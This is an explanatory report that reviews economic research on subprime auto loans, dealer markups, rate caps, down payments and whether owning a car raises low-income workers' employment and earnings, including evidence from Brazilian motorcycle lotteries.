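Markups appear to be a smaller problem for buyers like the care worker. Jansen, Kruger and Maturana (2023), in *Dealer Financing in the Subprime Auto Market*, found that arranging loans for subprime customers costs dealers money. They studied loans from one subprime lender that worked with 2,187 dealerships between 2004 and 2019. According to Texas McCombs' *When Credit Is Low, Car Dealers Offer a Break*, the study covered 243,032 loans to borrowers with a median credit score of 529 and a median income of $3,936 a month.

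The dealers marked up interest rates by an average of 1.02 percentage points. But they sold 99% of the loans to the lender for less than the buyer had borrowed, at an average discount of 4%. Even with the income from these markups, they lost an average of $301 per loan. They lost the most on customers with the lowest scores and incomes, and they did not make up for it by charging those customers more for the car, since their markups on cars were lowest for the same group.

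These results are compatible with the large markups that Grunewald and colleagues found, because the two studies covered very different borrowers. Many lenders want to lend to someone with a credit score of 750, so they pay dealers to bring them the loan. Few want to lend to someone with a score of 529, and those that do want more compensation for the risk. State law may cap the interest rate, and a higher rate would make the borrower more likely to default, so the lender gets some of that compensation by paying the dealer less for the loan. The dealer accepts because it would lose its profit on the car if the buyer could not get a loan.

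With a 4% discount, the lender would pay the dealer $14,400 for the care worker's $15,000 loan. Her contract would still charge 19.1% on $15,000. If she made every payment, the lender would earn about 21% a year on the $14,400.

A smaller discount can also pass the saving to the dealer instead of the borrower. Suppose a better model led the lender to accept 19.1%. The lender could then pay the dealer the full $15,000 and leave the care worker's rate unchanged. The dealer would gain $600, and she would gain nothing unless the dealer lowered the car's price to compete with other dealers.

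Smaller discounts could still help people who cannot get a car now. If a lender wants a $2,000 discount on an applicant's loan and the dealer would make only $1,500 on the car before the discount, the dealer will not sell to her. If a better model led the lender to reduce the discount to $1,000, the sale would be worthwhile. She would get the car, though her interest rate might be no lower than anyone else's.

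All of this evidence comes from one lender, and other lenders may rely less on discounts. According to Texas McCombs, Kruger thinks a crackdown on dealer financing could hurt subprime borrowers, since dealers usually subsidize their loans.

### Interest-rate caps

In *Loan Contracting in the Presence of Usury Limits*, Melzer and Schroeder (2015) counted 29 states that cap the interest rate on car loans. Some of these caps vary with the age of the car or the size of the loan. The lowest cap in each state averaged 21.5%, and the highest averaged 25.5%.

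Melzer and Schroeder examined records of about 28 million vehicle sales from 2011 to 2013 and found little sign that interest rate caps made loans cheaper. Risky borrowers got loans about as often in states with caps as in states without them, but more of their loans came from dealers that lend their own money.

These dealers can get around a rate cap by charging more for the car. A three-year loan of $9,000 at 30% costs $382 a month. If the state caps the rate at 20%, the dealer can raise the price of the car by $1,280 and lend $10,280 at 20%, and the payment is still $382. The dealer receives the same payments for the same car, so it does not mind which contract it writes. The buyer may not mind much either, unless she repays early. After a year, she would owe $7,507 on the 20% loan and $6,833 on the 30% loan.

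To test for this, Melzer and Schroeder looked at about 30,000 sales in which the dealer was also the lender. They used each buyer's credit score and the state's interest rate cap to predict whether the cap would affect the loan. On the loans it affected, the cap lowered the interest rate by about seven percentage points, but the loans were larger relative to the car's value, and monthly payments were no lower.

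In *Consumer Protection Laws in Auto Lending*, Brown and Jansen (2019) found the same trade-off in 250,000 subprime loans from 44 states. In their example, a buyer pays $294 a month for five years whether she borrows $10,000 at 25% or $11,078 at 20%.

Under a cap, the interest rate can therefore be a poor guide to whether better prediction has helped. Suppose a new model shows that the buyer of the $9,000 car is safer than the dealer thought, and that 25% would be enough instead of 30%. The dealer could write the contract as a loan of about $9,630 at 20%. Her payment would fall from $382 to $358, but the stated rate would still be 20%, so a study of interest rates alone would miss the saving.

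The dealer could also leave the price unchanged and keep the $24 a month. The used-car company that Einav and colleagues studied left its rates near the legal maximum after it began scoring applicants.

### Cheaper loans and more expensive cars

Car prices can absorb part of a saving even without a cap. A cheaper loan lets a buyer afford a higher price, so the seller may be able to charge more for the same car. Economists call this capitalization because the value of the better loan becomes part of the price.

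Argyle, Nadauld and colleagues (2018), in *The Capitalization of Consumer Financing into Durable Goods Prices*, used millions of used-car purchases to measure how loan terms affect car prices. Many lenders offer shorter loans on older cars. A lender might allow six years on a three-year-old car but only five on a four-year-old one. Lenders treat every car as a year older on January 1, so some buyers face a shorter loan and higher payments from that date. Other lenders change their terms at different ages, so their customers who buy the same model in the same month provide a comparison.

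An extra year to repay raised the price of a given car by 2.8%, or $560 on a $20,000 car. Some lenders also changed interest rates at the same car ages, and from this the researchers estimated that a rate one percentage point higher lowered the price by 0.9%.

The researchers think buyers with worse loans paid less for their cars because they bargained harder, since the car was worth less to them at the payment they faced. These buyers do not seem to have chosen cars in worse condition. The researchers found about 8,700 cars that sold again, and those first bought with worse loans did not sell for less the next time. Buyers with worse loans did not seem to spend longer shopping either.

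If the effect works the same way in reverse, cutting the care worker's rate by two points would raise the price of her $16,000 sedan by about $290. Borrowing the extra $290 would add about $7 to her monthly payment, leaving her with $9 of the $16 saving. The figure could be higher or lower for a subprime buyer, whose dealer may already be giving up some profit to make the sale.

She might also choose a different car. In the same study, buyers spent 1.95% less on their car for each extra percentage point on the interest rate. Less than half of that drop came from paying less for the same model, and the rest from choosing a cheaper model. Some buyers who got a lower rate would probably use the saving to buy a better car, so their monthly payments would fall by much less than if they had borrowed the same amount as before.

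## Would cheaper loans put more low-income households in cars?

A cheaper loan increases car ownership only if the borrower would otherwise have gone without a car. Most people who get a lower interest rate would have bought a car anyway. They save money or get a better car for the same payment, but the number of households with cars stays the same. New owners have to come from people who could not afford the old terms or had been turned down.

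### What a lower rate saves each month

Suppose a warehouse worker who has no car needs to borrow $12,000 to buy one. A lender offers her a five-year loan at 20% interest. The table compares that loan with a five-year loan at 15% and a six-year loan at 20%.

| Loan of $12,000 | Monthly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% over 60 months | $318 | $7,076 |
| 15% over 60 months | $285 | $5,129 |
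| 20% over 72 months | $287 | $8,695 |

A five-point cut is more than twice what the better model in the FinRegLab simulation might allow, and it saves her just over $30 a month. The lender can lower the payment by almost as much without a better model, by adding a year to the loan. But she then pays about $1,600 more in interest than on the original loan and is still making payments in the sixth year, when the car may need expensive repairs.

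She also has to insure, fuel and maintain the car. *Overcoming Information Asymmetries in Low-Income Lending* (Holmes, Isham and Wasilewski) cites a 1998 estimate that a family earning the minimum wage may spend as much as 14% of its income on owning a car, excluding the purchase price and major repairs. For one full-time worker, that was about $125 a month, or roughly $250 at today's prices. The estimate is too old to be a reliable guide to current costs, but it suggests that the five-point cut would lower the total monthly cost of her car by only about 6%. A rise in fuel prices could cancel the saving. If she drives 800 miles a month in a car that gets 25 miles per gallon, an increase of $1 a gallon would cost her $32 a month.

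### Cash on the day of purchase

For many low-income buyers, the decision to buy a car seems to depend more on the down payment than on the interest rate. *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending* (Adams, Einav and Levin, 2007) studied applications and sales at the used-car company from June 2001, when it began scoring its customers, to the end of 2004. About 34% of applicants bought a car.

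The company often changed its minimum down payments by different amounts for different credit categories, so similar applicants faced different requirements. Adams and colleagues used these changes to estimate how the down payment affects sales, and used changes in the company's pricing formula to estimate the effect of the car's price.

| Change in terms | Change in the share of applicants who buy |
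|---|---|
| Minimum down payment $100 higher | −3.0 points |
| Car price $100 higher | −0.1 points |
| Interest rate one point higher | −0.13 points |

Asking for another $100 in cash therefore cut sales by about 9%. The price of the car would have to rise by almost $2,900 to have the same effect, which would add a little over $100 to the monthly payment for more than three years. Most of these buyers default and never pay the full price, but that explains only a small part of the difference. A buyer who could borrow and save freely would behave this way only if paying $1,000 today seemed no worse than paying $15,150 a year from now, so it is more likely that she does not have another $100.

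By the same estimates, cutting the interest rate by five percentage points would raise the share of applicants who buy a car by less than one percentage point. Lowering the down payment by $22 would have the same effect.

The result for the down payment is much firmer than the other two. Adams and colleagues also isolated price changes in a different way and found that $100 in cash mattered as much as $956 on the price, which is still a large gap. The interest rate had a small effect however they measured it, but about half the loans were already at the legal maximum, so rates did not vary much. They also studied only people who had come to the dealership and applied, and a lower advertised rate might bring in more applicants. But some of the applicants who didn't buy probably bought a car elsewhere or already had one, so a lost sale does not always mean a household without a car.

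Sales also jumped when customers had cash. In February, when many low-income workers receive a tax refund, the company got 23% more applications than in other months, and 40% of applicants bought a car, compared with 33% in other months. Purchases more than tripled among households with two or more dependents and an income below $1,500 a month, which could receive a tax credit of around $4,000. Purchases hardly rose among households with no dependents and an income above $3,500 a month, which would probably receive no credit. The company asked for almost $150 more down in February than in other months, so better offers do not explain the jump.

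Some of these buyers may have been waiting for the refund to buy a car they would have bought later in the year anyway. The February jump is good evidence that they were short of cash, but it does not show how many more of them would own cars if they needed less cash to buy one.

This suggests that better prediction could widen car ownership by lowering down payments rather than interest rates. A lender that trusts its model could ask low-risk applicants for less money upfront. The used-car company already did this to some extent, and at one point let its safest customers put down as little as $400.

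### Why lenders want a down payment

A smaller down payment means a bigger loan, and buyers with bigger loans default more often. One possible reason is that a bigger debt makes the same buyer less likely to repay (moral hazard). Another is that people who are already likely to default choose to borrow more (adverse selection). A better model can help lenders with adverse selection by identifying risky buyers, but it cannot make a larger debt easier to repay.

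Einav's (2013) lecture notes on credit markets describe the ideal way to separate moral hazard from adverse selection. A lender would assign loan sizes at random to measure moral hazard, then let buyers choose their own to measure both effects together. Adams and colleagues had no such experiment for the used-car company, so they approximated it in two steps.

They first predicted each buyer's down payment from her income, credit category, car and loan terms. Suppose they predict $900 and a buyer puts down $600. The $300 gap may reflect something she knows and the company does not, for example that her employer is about to cut her hours. They then compared buyers with the same gap whose loans differed in size because the company had changed its car prices or minimum down payments.

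Among these buyers, an extra $1,000 of debt raised the risk of default at each stage of the loan by 17%. If 61% of buyers would otherwise have defaulted, about 67% would default with the larger loan. When Adams and colleagues left the gap out of the calculation, the increase was 27%, and they attribute the additional ten percentage points to adverse selection. Moral hazard therefore seems to be a larger problem than adverse selection, and better prediction does less to solve it.

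The 17% figure is uncertain. Estimates based on only one kind of price or down payment change ranged from 9% to 24%. The estimate also depends on the assumption that these changes affected repayment only through loan size. But the general finding is hard to dismiss, and it gives the company a reason to limit how much it lends even to borrowers whose risk it can judge well. Once a loan passed $10,000 to $12,000, depending on the buyer's risk, lending more reduced the total the company could expect to collect.

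Borrowers were also less likely to default on cheaper loans. Each additional percentage point of interest was associated with a 2.2% higher risk of default, and each extra month on the loan with a 1.5% higher risk. If these estimates hold for larger changes, cutting the rate by five points would lower the share of buyers who default from 61% to about 57%, while adding a year to the loan would raise it to about 68%. The two offers that cost the warehouse worker almost the same each month would then carry very different risks of default. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on loan size, which the method was designed to isolate, and most of the company's loans ran for 35 to 45 months.

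A lower rate might therefore help more people keep a car than buy one. For every 100 applicants to this company, a five-point cut would add less than one buyer and prevent one or two defaults among the 34 who already buy.

### Who the extra buyers would be

People who buy only because the down payment is lower tend to be risky. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2010) estimated this in *Contract Pricing in Consumer Credit Markets* from the same company's records, by comparing applicants' chances of default if each had a loan of the same size.

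| Group of applicants | Chance of default |
|---|---|
| Average buyer | 59% |
| Average applicant who did not buy | 62% |
| Buyer who would drop out if the down payment rose slightly | 66% |

The down payment therefore screens buyers, because someone who struggles to find another $100 today is more likely to miss a payment later. If the company asked everyone for a slightly smaller down payment, about two of the extra buyers would default for each one who repaid.

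A buyer who chooses to make a larger down payment than required tends to make more of her loan payments, mainly because she borrows less. Einav and colleagues considered two applicants who look identical and receive the same offer, one of whom puts down $500 more. The researchers expect her to make 2.3% more of her payments because buyers who choose to put down more are safer borrowers, and another 19.3% more because her loan is smaller.

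Prediction could still help by letting the lender reduce the down payment only for people likely to repay. In the researchers' simulations, the company's expected profit per applicant was $299 with the best single down payment for everyone and $366 with the best one for each credit category. It would have been about $586 if the company had also known what applicants privately knew when they decided whether to buy and how much to put down. Its credit categories therefore captured less than a quarter of the possible gain.

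That leaves plenty of room for a better model, but higher profit does not necessarily mean more car owners. The most profitable policy in the simulations required somewhat smaller down payments than the company did from safe applicants and larger ones from risky applicants, which would have deterred some of the risky ones from buying. It also charged risky buyers lower prices, because a larger loan reduced their chances of repaying more than it did for safe buyers.

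### Borrowers who focus on the monthly payment

Lenders can also lower monthly payments by offering longer loans, and low-income households seem to respond more to this than to a lower interest rate. In *Credit Constraints in the Market for Consumer Durables*, Attanasio, Goldberg and Kyriazidou (2008) used a national survey of household spending to estimate how loan terms affect how much people borrow for cars. All but high-income households responded strongly to the length of the loan and much less to the interest rate. As income rose, length mattered less and the rate mattered more. The loans date from 1984 to 1995 (Attanasio and colleagues, 2000 draft), when car loans were generally shorter than they are now.

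Attanasio and colleagues think this happens because poorer households cannot borrow as much as they would like. A household short of cash every month may reasonably accept a higher total cost in return for a lower payment.

Another explanation, which Momeni also suggests, is that many buyers aim for a particular monthly payment. Argyle, Nadauld and Palmer (2019) argue this in *Monthly Payment Targeting and the Demand for Maturity*, using records from 319 lenders, mostly credit unions. Many of these lenders offer better terms to borrowers whose credit score is just above a cut-off, such as 640. At the average cut-off, borrowers just above it paid interest rates 1.3 percentage points lower and had slightly longer loans than otherwise similar borrowers just below it.

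Borrowers just above the cut-offs took out larger loans rather than lowering their monthly payments, which were about the same as those of borrowers just below. Payments also clustered at round numbers, especially $200, $300 and $400. Both patterns appeared among borrowers with high scores as well as low ones, so a shortage of cash cannot fully explain them.

If the warehouse worker behaves this way, she will keep paying $318 a month when her rate falls to 15%, and borrow about $13,360 instead of $12,000. She will get a better car, unless the dealer just charges more for the same one, but she was going to buy a car either way. The borrowers studied were much better off than she is, however, with a median credit score of 714 and a median interest rate of 4%.

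A better car might help a borrower keep up with the loan. When the used-car company knew why a customer had defaulted, the cause was an accident, breakdown or theft in 10% to 25% of cases. Adams and colleagues found that when two buyers had loans of the same size, the risk of default was about 2% lower for each extra $100 the company had spent on the car. An extra $100 of debt raised the risk by almost as much. So whether a bigger loan for a better car makes default more likely depends on how much of the money goes into the car rather than the dealer's markup.

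Worse loan terms also seem to lead many people to buy a cheaper car rather than none. In their study of car prices, Argyle and colleagues found that borrowers who could get only a shorter loan spent less, mostly by choosing lower-quality cars, which offset 60% to 90% of the increase in their monthly payment. But the study covers only people who bought a car. Someone already considering the cheapest car available can't trade down and may have to go without.

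### Lending to people whom other lenders refuse

Approving more applicants is a more direct way to increase car ownership than lowering rates. The study of employment records showed that better information can lead lenders to approve more people, although some of them might have bought a car anyway from a dealer that lends its own money.

Nonprofit lenders have tried seeking out people whom other lenders refuse. Holmes and colleagues examined Working Wheels, which the Vermont Development Credit Union started in 1998 with help from state welfare funds. Local antipoverty agencies referred most of the applicants. Of these applicants, 57% had no credit score, and more than 60% of the rest scored below 600.

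The credit union accepted references from employers and landlords and allowed higher debts relative to income than most lenders. It gave many rejected applicants a plan for improving their finances and encouraged them to apply again. When a borrower fell behind, a loan officer phoned her and, if the problem continued, met her to work out how she could repay, instead of quickly repossessing the car.

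By June 2002, Working Wheels had made almost 300 loans averaging $2,580, which is less than $5,000 in today's money and far below the $12,000 in the example. The interest rate was usually 9.5% if the car secured the loan and 14.5% if it did not, while other Vermont lenders charged people with credit scores in the 500s almost 18%. On a two-year loan of average size, the difference between 18% and 9.5% is only about $10 a month. The program therefore probably helped mainly by lending to these people at all and by financing cars cheap enough for them to pay off.

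Holmes and colleagues tested whether the credit union's relationships with applicants helped it judge them. Applicants with closer ties to the credit union were more likely to get a loan, particularly if they had no credit score, and they were less likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers. The relationship may have helped them repay, because they got advice or did not want to let the loan officer down. They may also have been more reliable to begin with, since keeping up an account takes some organization. In either case, the credit union had useful information that a credit report lacks. A large lender that receives applications from a dealer would find it hard to get the same information.

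MIT Solve's *Better Car, Better Job, Better Life* describes a newer nonprofit lender in the lender's own words. The lender works in four states and has lent to nearly 2,000 people. Many of its clients have subprime or deep subprime credit. It checks that a client's budget can cover insurance and fuel as well as the loan, then finds them a two- to four-year-old car with fewer than 60,000 miles and an extended warranty. The warranty should cover some of the repair bills that lead people to default. The lender is also starting to use AI to compare applicants with its past borrowers, but a staff member still talks to each applicant and makes the decision.

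The lender reports that its clients' credit scores rise by an average of 157 points and that each client saves $20,000 over a loan of about five years. The savings figure is hard to believe as an average, because a typical buy-here-pay-here customer with poor credit pays only about $22,300 in total, going by the Federal Reserve staff note's figures. The lender may be comparing its loans with very expensive financing for the same, newer car. It doesn't report a default rate, which would be the best measure of how well it chooses borrowers.

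The lender gets only 40% of its revenue from interest and depends on grants and donations for much of the rest. It hopes to support itself within five years. A better model could reduce its losses and the time its staff spend on each application, but the lender would still have to pay for coaching clients and helping them choose a car. If this help is part of the reason clients repay, a commercial lender that copied only the model would probably have more defaults.

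## Does having a car raise employment and earnings?

Americans with cars are more likely to work than Americans without them, but this alone does not show that having a car helps people find jobs. People with jobs can more easily afford cars, and good health, persistence or helpful relatives can lead to both. If a man finds work and buys a car with his first few paychecks, a survey a year later will record that he gained both, but not necessarily which came first.

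A car should raise employment and earnings because it widens the area in which someone can look for work and makes it easier to arrive on time, as the urban planner Michael Smart points out in slides for the UCLA Arrowhead Symposium (2019). Both matter more for people with low-paid jobs, who often work evenings or have schedules that keep changing. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Ideally, researchers would give cars to some applicants at random and compare them with the rest. Only one of the studies below, on motorcycles in Brazil, comes close to this.

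### Random vouchers, but not random cars

The most widely quoted American figure comes from Moving to Opportunity, a federal housing experiment that began in 1994 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Officials randomly assigned low-income families to three groups. One got rent vouchers usable only in low-poverty neighborhoods, one got ordinary vouchers, and one got none.

*A Driving Factor in Moving to Opportunity* (Blumenberg and Pierce, 2016) followed 3,199 of these households until 2000 or 2001. Over that time, 28% gained a car and 56% never had one. After adjusting for other differences, people with a car were about twice as likely to find a job as people without one, and four times as likely to have a job at both the first and second surveys.

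Officials assigned the vouchers at random, but not the cars, and the vouchers had no detectable effect on employment. The finding about cars therefore comes from an ordinary comparison between people who had cars and people who did not, and the random assignment of vouchers does not make it more reliable.

Another result from the same families suggests caution about the effect of cars. *Transportation Access, Residential Location, and Economic Opportunity* (Blumenberg, Pierce and Smart 2015) reports that people living within a 15-minute walk of a bus stop were 14 times as likely to have a job at both surveys. So were people who moved to a neighborhood with better transit. But neither made people who were out of work more likely to find a job. A bus stop is very unlikely to have such a large effect on keeping a job. Blumenberg and Pierce suggest that people who already have jobs may move to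 places where they can commute by transit. People with jobs may also buy cars to get to work.

Blumenberg and colleagues studied a second voucher program, Welfare to Work, in five other cities. Its follow-up survey asked about cars mainly when the respondent had a job, so the researchers could not reliably track who gained or lost one. People who owned a car at the start were more likely to find work later and to keep it. Because they already had the car, it is less likely to have been the result of a new job. But the researchers could not rule out that car owners were more skilled or motivated. Their analysis of earnings in Moving to Opportunity gives that concern some support, because unmeasured traits associated with higher earnings were also associated with owning a car.

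### Insurance prices and welfare rules

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect if they find something that makes cars cheaper or easier to own for some people but does not otherwise affect their work. Economists call this an instrument. Researchers then divide the gap in employment by the gap in car ownership, which scales up the employment gap, as in Khoei's study of automated lending. If car ownership is ten percentage points higher where insurance is cheap and employment is two points higher, the estimated effect of having a car on employment is 20 percentage points. But if those places also have slightly more jobs, the estimate could be far too high, because the division scales up that difference too.

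Raphael and Rice (2002), in *Car ownership, employment, and earnings*, were among the first to try this. Ong (2001), in *Car Ownership and Welfare-to-Work*, reports that an early version of their work used differences between states in gas taxes and average insurance premiums, and found that cars significantly raised employment. Ong objected mainly that state averages leave out large differences in premiums within a state. States with expensive insurance may also have different job markets from those where it is cheap.

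Ong instead compared neighborhoods within Los Angeles, using a survey of 770 single mothers whose welfare program required them to prepare for work. Of those with a car in the household, 60% had a job, compared with 46% of those without one. Adjusting for education, past earnings and other characteristics reduced the gap from 14 to 12 percentage points.

Ong then used local insurance prices and neighborhood population density to predict who would own a car. Insurance for the same hypothetical driver cost between $679 and $1,275 a year, depending on the ZIP code. Women predicted to own a car were 9 percentage points more likely to work than the others. Ong gives the same figure in the version published in 2002.

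The 9-point gap in employment does not measure the effect of owning a car, though it is often read that way, because the two groups did not differ much in ownership. By the draft's figures, about 56% of the predicted owners had a car, compared with 44% of the others. For that 12-point difference to explain the whole gap in employment, owning a car would have to raise a woman's chance of working by 75 points. That is hardly possible, since 46% of the women without cars were already working.

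Some of this may be chance, since the sample is so small, but the neighborhoods probably also differed in ways that affect work. Insurance cost more in mostly minority neighborhoods, and Ong cites evidence that employers avoid recruiting in poor minority neighborhoods, so women there would have had more trouble finding a job even with a car. The study therefore supports the idea that cars help but gives little indication of how much.

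Welfare rules provide another instrument. States used to deny welfare to families whose car was worth more than a set limit. Blumenberg and colleagues note that Congress abolished the federal limit of $1,500 in 1996, and that 26 states let families on welfare keep at least one vehicle by 1999. The economist James Sullivan studied the effect of these limits in *Welfare Reform, Saving, and Vehicle Ownership*. Single mothers with no more than a high school education were 17% less likely to own a car in a state with a $1,000 limit than in a state with no limit, according to Notre Dame Magazine.

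Baum (2009), in *The effects of vehicle ownership on employment*, used these rules to study the same kind of mothers and found that owning a vehicle raised employment and made women on welfare more likely to leave the program and work. The effect was similar in cities and rural areas, which is a little surprising if cars help mainly by making up for poor bus service.

The weakness of this instrument is that states were changing many welfare rules at once. The 1996 law also brought time limits and strict work requirements, and left much of the detail to the states. If the states with looser rules on cars also did more to help mothers find jobs, Baum's estimate of the effect of cars would include the effect of that help.

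*The Effect of Welfare Asset Rules on Auto Ownership* (Rice and Bansak, 2014) tested the same approach using a survey that followed single mothers without a college degree over time. A simple comparison and a basic version of the instrument both showed that cars had a large effect on employment, but the study found no effect after accounting for whether each woman had previously had a car and a job.

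The large estimates therefore depend on comparing women who may already have differed before the welfare rules could have affected them. Cars may still make a difference, though. Once the researchers accounted for who had owned a car before, the rules predicted much less well who would own one later, so the later estimates were less precise.

### A lottery for motorcycles

The strongest evidence comes from Brazil, where millions of people buy motorcycles through groups called *consórcios*. Each member pays the same amount every month, typically for about four years, and each month the group uses the money to buy motorcycles for a few members. Members who have received one keep paying until the group ends. The groups hardly screen applicants, but they can take the motorcycle back if a member stops paying.

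*Financial Access and Labor Market Outcomes* (Van Doornik, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) uses the monthly lotteries in which each of these groups must award at least one motorcycle. Each member gets a ticket number when the group starts, and a formula in the contract turns the national lottery result into a winning ticket number. Two people who joined the same group can therefore get their motorcycles years apart by chance.

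Most groups also hold auctions, in which a member can move ahead by paying a large part of the price early. This complicates the comparison because the people left waiting for the lottery are no longer a random selection. For example, someone who has just lost a job may be unable to bid, and someone with a good job nearby may be in no hurry.

The researchers avoided this problem by working out who would have won without auctions. Suppose a group of 150 people awards three motorcycles a month for 50 months, one by lottery and two by auction. Applying the formula to each month's national lottery result gives 50 predicted winners, and members can't influence who they are. In the July 2023 draft by Van Doornik and colleagues, a predicted win raised the chance of having actually won by 22 to 24 percentage points. The researchers then scaled up the differences in employment and pay to account for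 this. A lottery draw is a far more believable instrument than insurance prices or welfare rules.

They matched the winners in 8,777 groups to records of every formal job in Brazil from 2003 to 2015. The table shows the effects of winning reported in the same draft.

| Outcome | Year of winning | Four years later | Five or more years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a formal job | +1.3 points | +5.1 points | +6.6 points |
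| Salary in a formal job | +2.6% | +5.6% | +8.0% |
| Distance from home to work | +3.6% | +11.0% | +15.3% |
| Distance from work to nearest transit stop | +1.0% | +4.3% | +5.9% |

About 41% of the members would otherwise have had a formal job, so the long-run gain is a relative increase of roughly one-sixth. Winners took jobs farther from home and from public transport, which suggests that employment rose because they could search more widely. The average member had about 2,800 formal jobs within one kilometer of home and 179,000 within 20 kilometers. There was no sign that winners were already doing better before they won.

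The long-run figures are less certain than the earlier ones. Most groups last about four years, so after five years almost no members are still waiting for a motorcycle, and the researchers have to assume that its effect is the same whenever someone gets it. They tested this assumption in several ways, and it seems to hold. In any case, the gains were already substantial after four years.

The employment figure may also overstate how many people started working, because many Brazilians work informally, without a registered contract. Some winners probably moved from an informal job to a formal one. The increase in salaries is less likely to reflect a shift to formal work, because it was about the same in places with little informal work and formal working hours did not rise.

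On the other hand, the estimates understate the benefit of having a motorcycle. About 23% of the members had stopped paying by the time their ticket came up and never got a motorcycle, and another 16% defaulted afterward. The study counts all of them as winners because leaving them out would have made the comparison less random.

### How the 12–15% return works

In the published study, the estimated return on buying a motorcycle is 12 to 15% a year after inflation. Van Doornik and colleagues explain the lower figure in their January 2023 draft. The average motorcycle cost 46% of a member's yearly salary. The researchers took the increase in pay, subtracted 8% for income tax, and assumed the raise would last 20 years, about the longest a motorcycle can last. The return is the discount rate at which the present value of those gains equals the cost of the motorcycle, which came to 11.9%. Adjusting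 for members who never got a motorcycle or lost it raised the return to 17.4% in that draft.

This calculation counts higher pay only for people who already had formal jobs, so it leaves out the benefit to people who moved into one. It also leaves out the costs of fuel, insurance and repairs. The 11.9% return assumes that the increase in pay lasts 20 years, and if it lasted only ten, the return would fall to roughly 4%. The increase might well outlast the motorcycle, since a better job can lead to another good job, but the records follow people for at most ten years after they won.

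Gains were larger for younger members and in places with fewer employers and transit stops. They were also larger for lower-paid members, who had the least money to buy a motorcycle outright. In the January draft, members whose initial salary was 10% lower had a further 0.8-percentage-point rise in formal employment.

### From Brazilian motorcycles to American cars

Like subprime auto borrowers, members of the Brazilian groups wanted a vehicle but could not pay for it at once, had to make monthly payments, and could lose the vehicle if they stopped. This makes the study more relevant to cheaper loans than an experiment that gave vehicles away, because having to make payments may itself push people to work. Much of the United States also has few bus stops and jobs that are far apart, the conditions in which Brazilians gained most.

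The costs are harder to compare. Suppose the warehouse worker earns $30,000 a year and borrows $12,000 for a car at 20% over five years. The car's price is 40% of her yearly pay, slightly less than the Brazilian figure. But she will pay about $7,100 in interest, which adds 59% to the price, while a Brazilian group's fee adds about 17%. Her car is also used and costs more to run than a motorcycle.

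If the car raised her pay by 8%, she would earn an extra $2,400 a year before tax. It would take her eight years to cover the $19,100 in loan payments, even if the car cost nothing to run. At 15% interest, it would take a little over seven years. By this measure, the car would pay for itself only if it lasted long after the loan ended, or if it led to a much bigger raise than the Brazilians got.

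Americans without a car may also be in a different situation from Brazilians without a vehicle. In a 2014 survey that Van Doornik and colleagues cite, at least 24% of Brazilians had neither a car nor a motorcycle, while more than 91% of American households have a vehicle. Many subprime borrowers are replacing a car, and a newer one probably helps their employment less than a first one would. Even in carless households, 30% of low-income adults got to work in a private vehicle in 2010, often by sharing or borrowing one, according to Blumenberg and colleagues.

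For many American families, being without a car is also temporary. Smart and Klein (2015), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Cars, Transit, and Employment Outcomes*, found that 13% of families had no car in a typical year between 1999 and 2011, but only 5% had none in all seven surveys over that period. Poor families moved in and out of car ownership especially often. A new loan may therefore help someone buy a car a year or two sooner, rather than give one to someone who would never have had one. The Brazilian lottery measures a similar effect, that of getting a motorcycle sooner, since most of the people still waiting would eventually get one.

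American programs that help people buy cars could provide a more direct test. Smart and Klein count at least 120 of them, most of which make small loans at little or no interest or match what families save. A program with more qualified applicants than loans could choose borrowers by lottery, then compare their jobs and earnings with those of the applicants who missed out. Comparing clients' earnings before and after they get a car would not be enough, because many people probably apply just as they are about to start a job.

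### Whether the extra income covers the cost

Smart and Klein compared the income a car brings in with what it costs. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968, and looked at how each family's income changed after it gained or lost a car. Comparing each family with itself over time controls for traits that stay the same, such as education, but not for changes that affect both car ownership and income, such as recovering from an illness.

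Going from no car to one car per adult was associated with a 9% rise in poor families' income the next year, or about $2,300 in 2013 dollars. Owning and running a used car cost these families just over $4,100 a year, including the purchase, so the typical poor family seemed to lose about $1,800 a year on the car. The income gain was smaller, about $1,900, for families in which neither the head nor a spouse had a college degree.

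The gain for poor families is uncertain enough that it could exceed the cost. The method also leaves out much of a car's possible effect on income, because Smart and Klein held constant the number of family members working at the next survey. If a car helped a mother go from no job to a full-time one, their estimate would probably leave out most of her new wages.

They also found that among poor families, having one car per adult lowered the odds that the head or spouse would be unemployed two years later by about 10%. Since 13.5% were unemployed on average, that is only about one percentage point. But this measure counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a car that encouraged a parent at home to start looking would raise unemployment at first.

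Smart and Klein later reached a more favorable conclusion, that the benefits of a car probably outweigh the costs for most people. Their later article looked at individuals' employment and earnings instead of family income. In 2019 slides, Smart estimated the gain at about $10,000 a year. The later analysis seems to have compared people with cars to similar people without them, so some of the $10,000 may reflect differences between the groups that the survey did not measure. The true gain could easily lie between the two estimates.

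A simple calculation shows how large the effect on employment would have to be. The $4,100 that poor families spent is roughly $6,000 a year in today's money. If a person without a job could earn $30,000, a car would pay for itself on average if it raised her chance of working by

$6,000 ÷ $30,000 = 20 percentage points

The required 20-point increase in employment would be higher after taxes and lost benefits. In Brazil, winning a motorcycle raised formal employment by about a third of the 20 points. Saving $16 a month on loan interest would lower the required increase only slightly, to a little over 19 points.

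The gain from having a car varies widely around the average, though. A car may be worth the whole $30,000 to someone with a job offer at a warehouse that no bus reaches, but add nothing to the income of someone who can walk to work. A lender's model predicts whether a borrower will repay, not how much she will gain from the car. The two may be correlated to some extent, because a borrower who needs her car to earn a living has a strong reason to keep paying for it.

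Families also use cars to take children to school, buy cheaper groceries and get to the doctor. These benefits can make a car worth having even if it does not pay for itself, but they do not help the family make the monthly payment.

### Buses and trains as an alternative

Going without a car is a disadvantage largely because American jobs are spread out. In the 100 largest metropolitan areas, only 23% of employees work within three miles of the city center, while 43% work more than ten miles from it, according to Blumenberg and colleagues. Transit reaches the neighborhoods of 94% of city residents but only 58% of suburban residents. Even in Boston and San Francisco, which have good transit by American standards, transit trips take much longer than car trips because riders have to walk to the stop, wait and often change lines.

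Blumenberg and colleagues also looked at studies that directly compared cars with transit, including Gurley and Bruce (2005), and report that cars did more to help people find and keep jobs. Among the Moving to Opportunity families, someone would have had to live in a neighborhood with transit access almost eight standard deviations above the regional average to gain as much in earnings from transit as from owning a car, and hardly any such neighborhoods exist.

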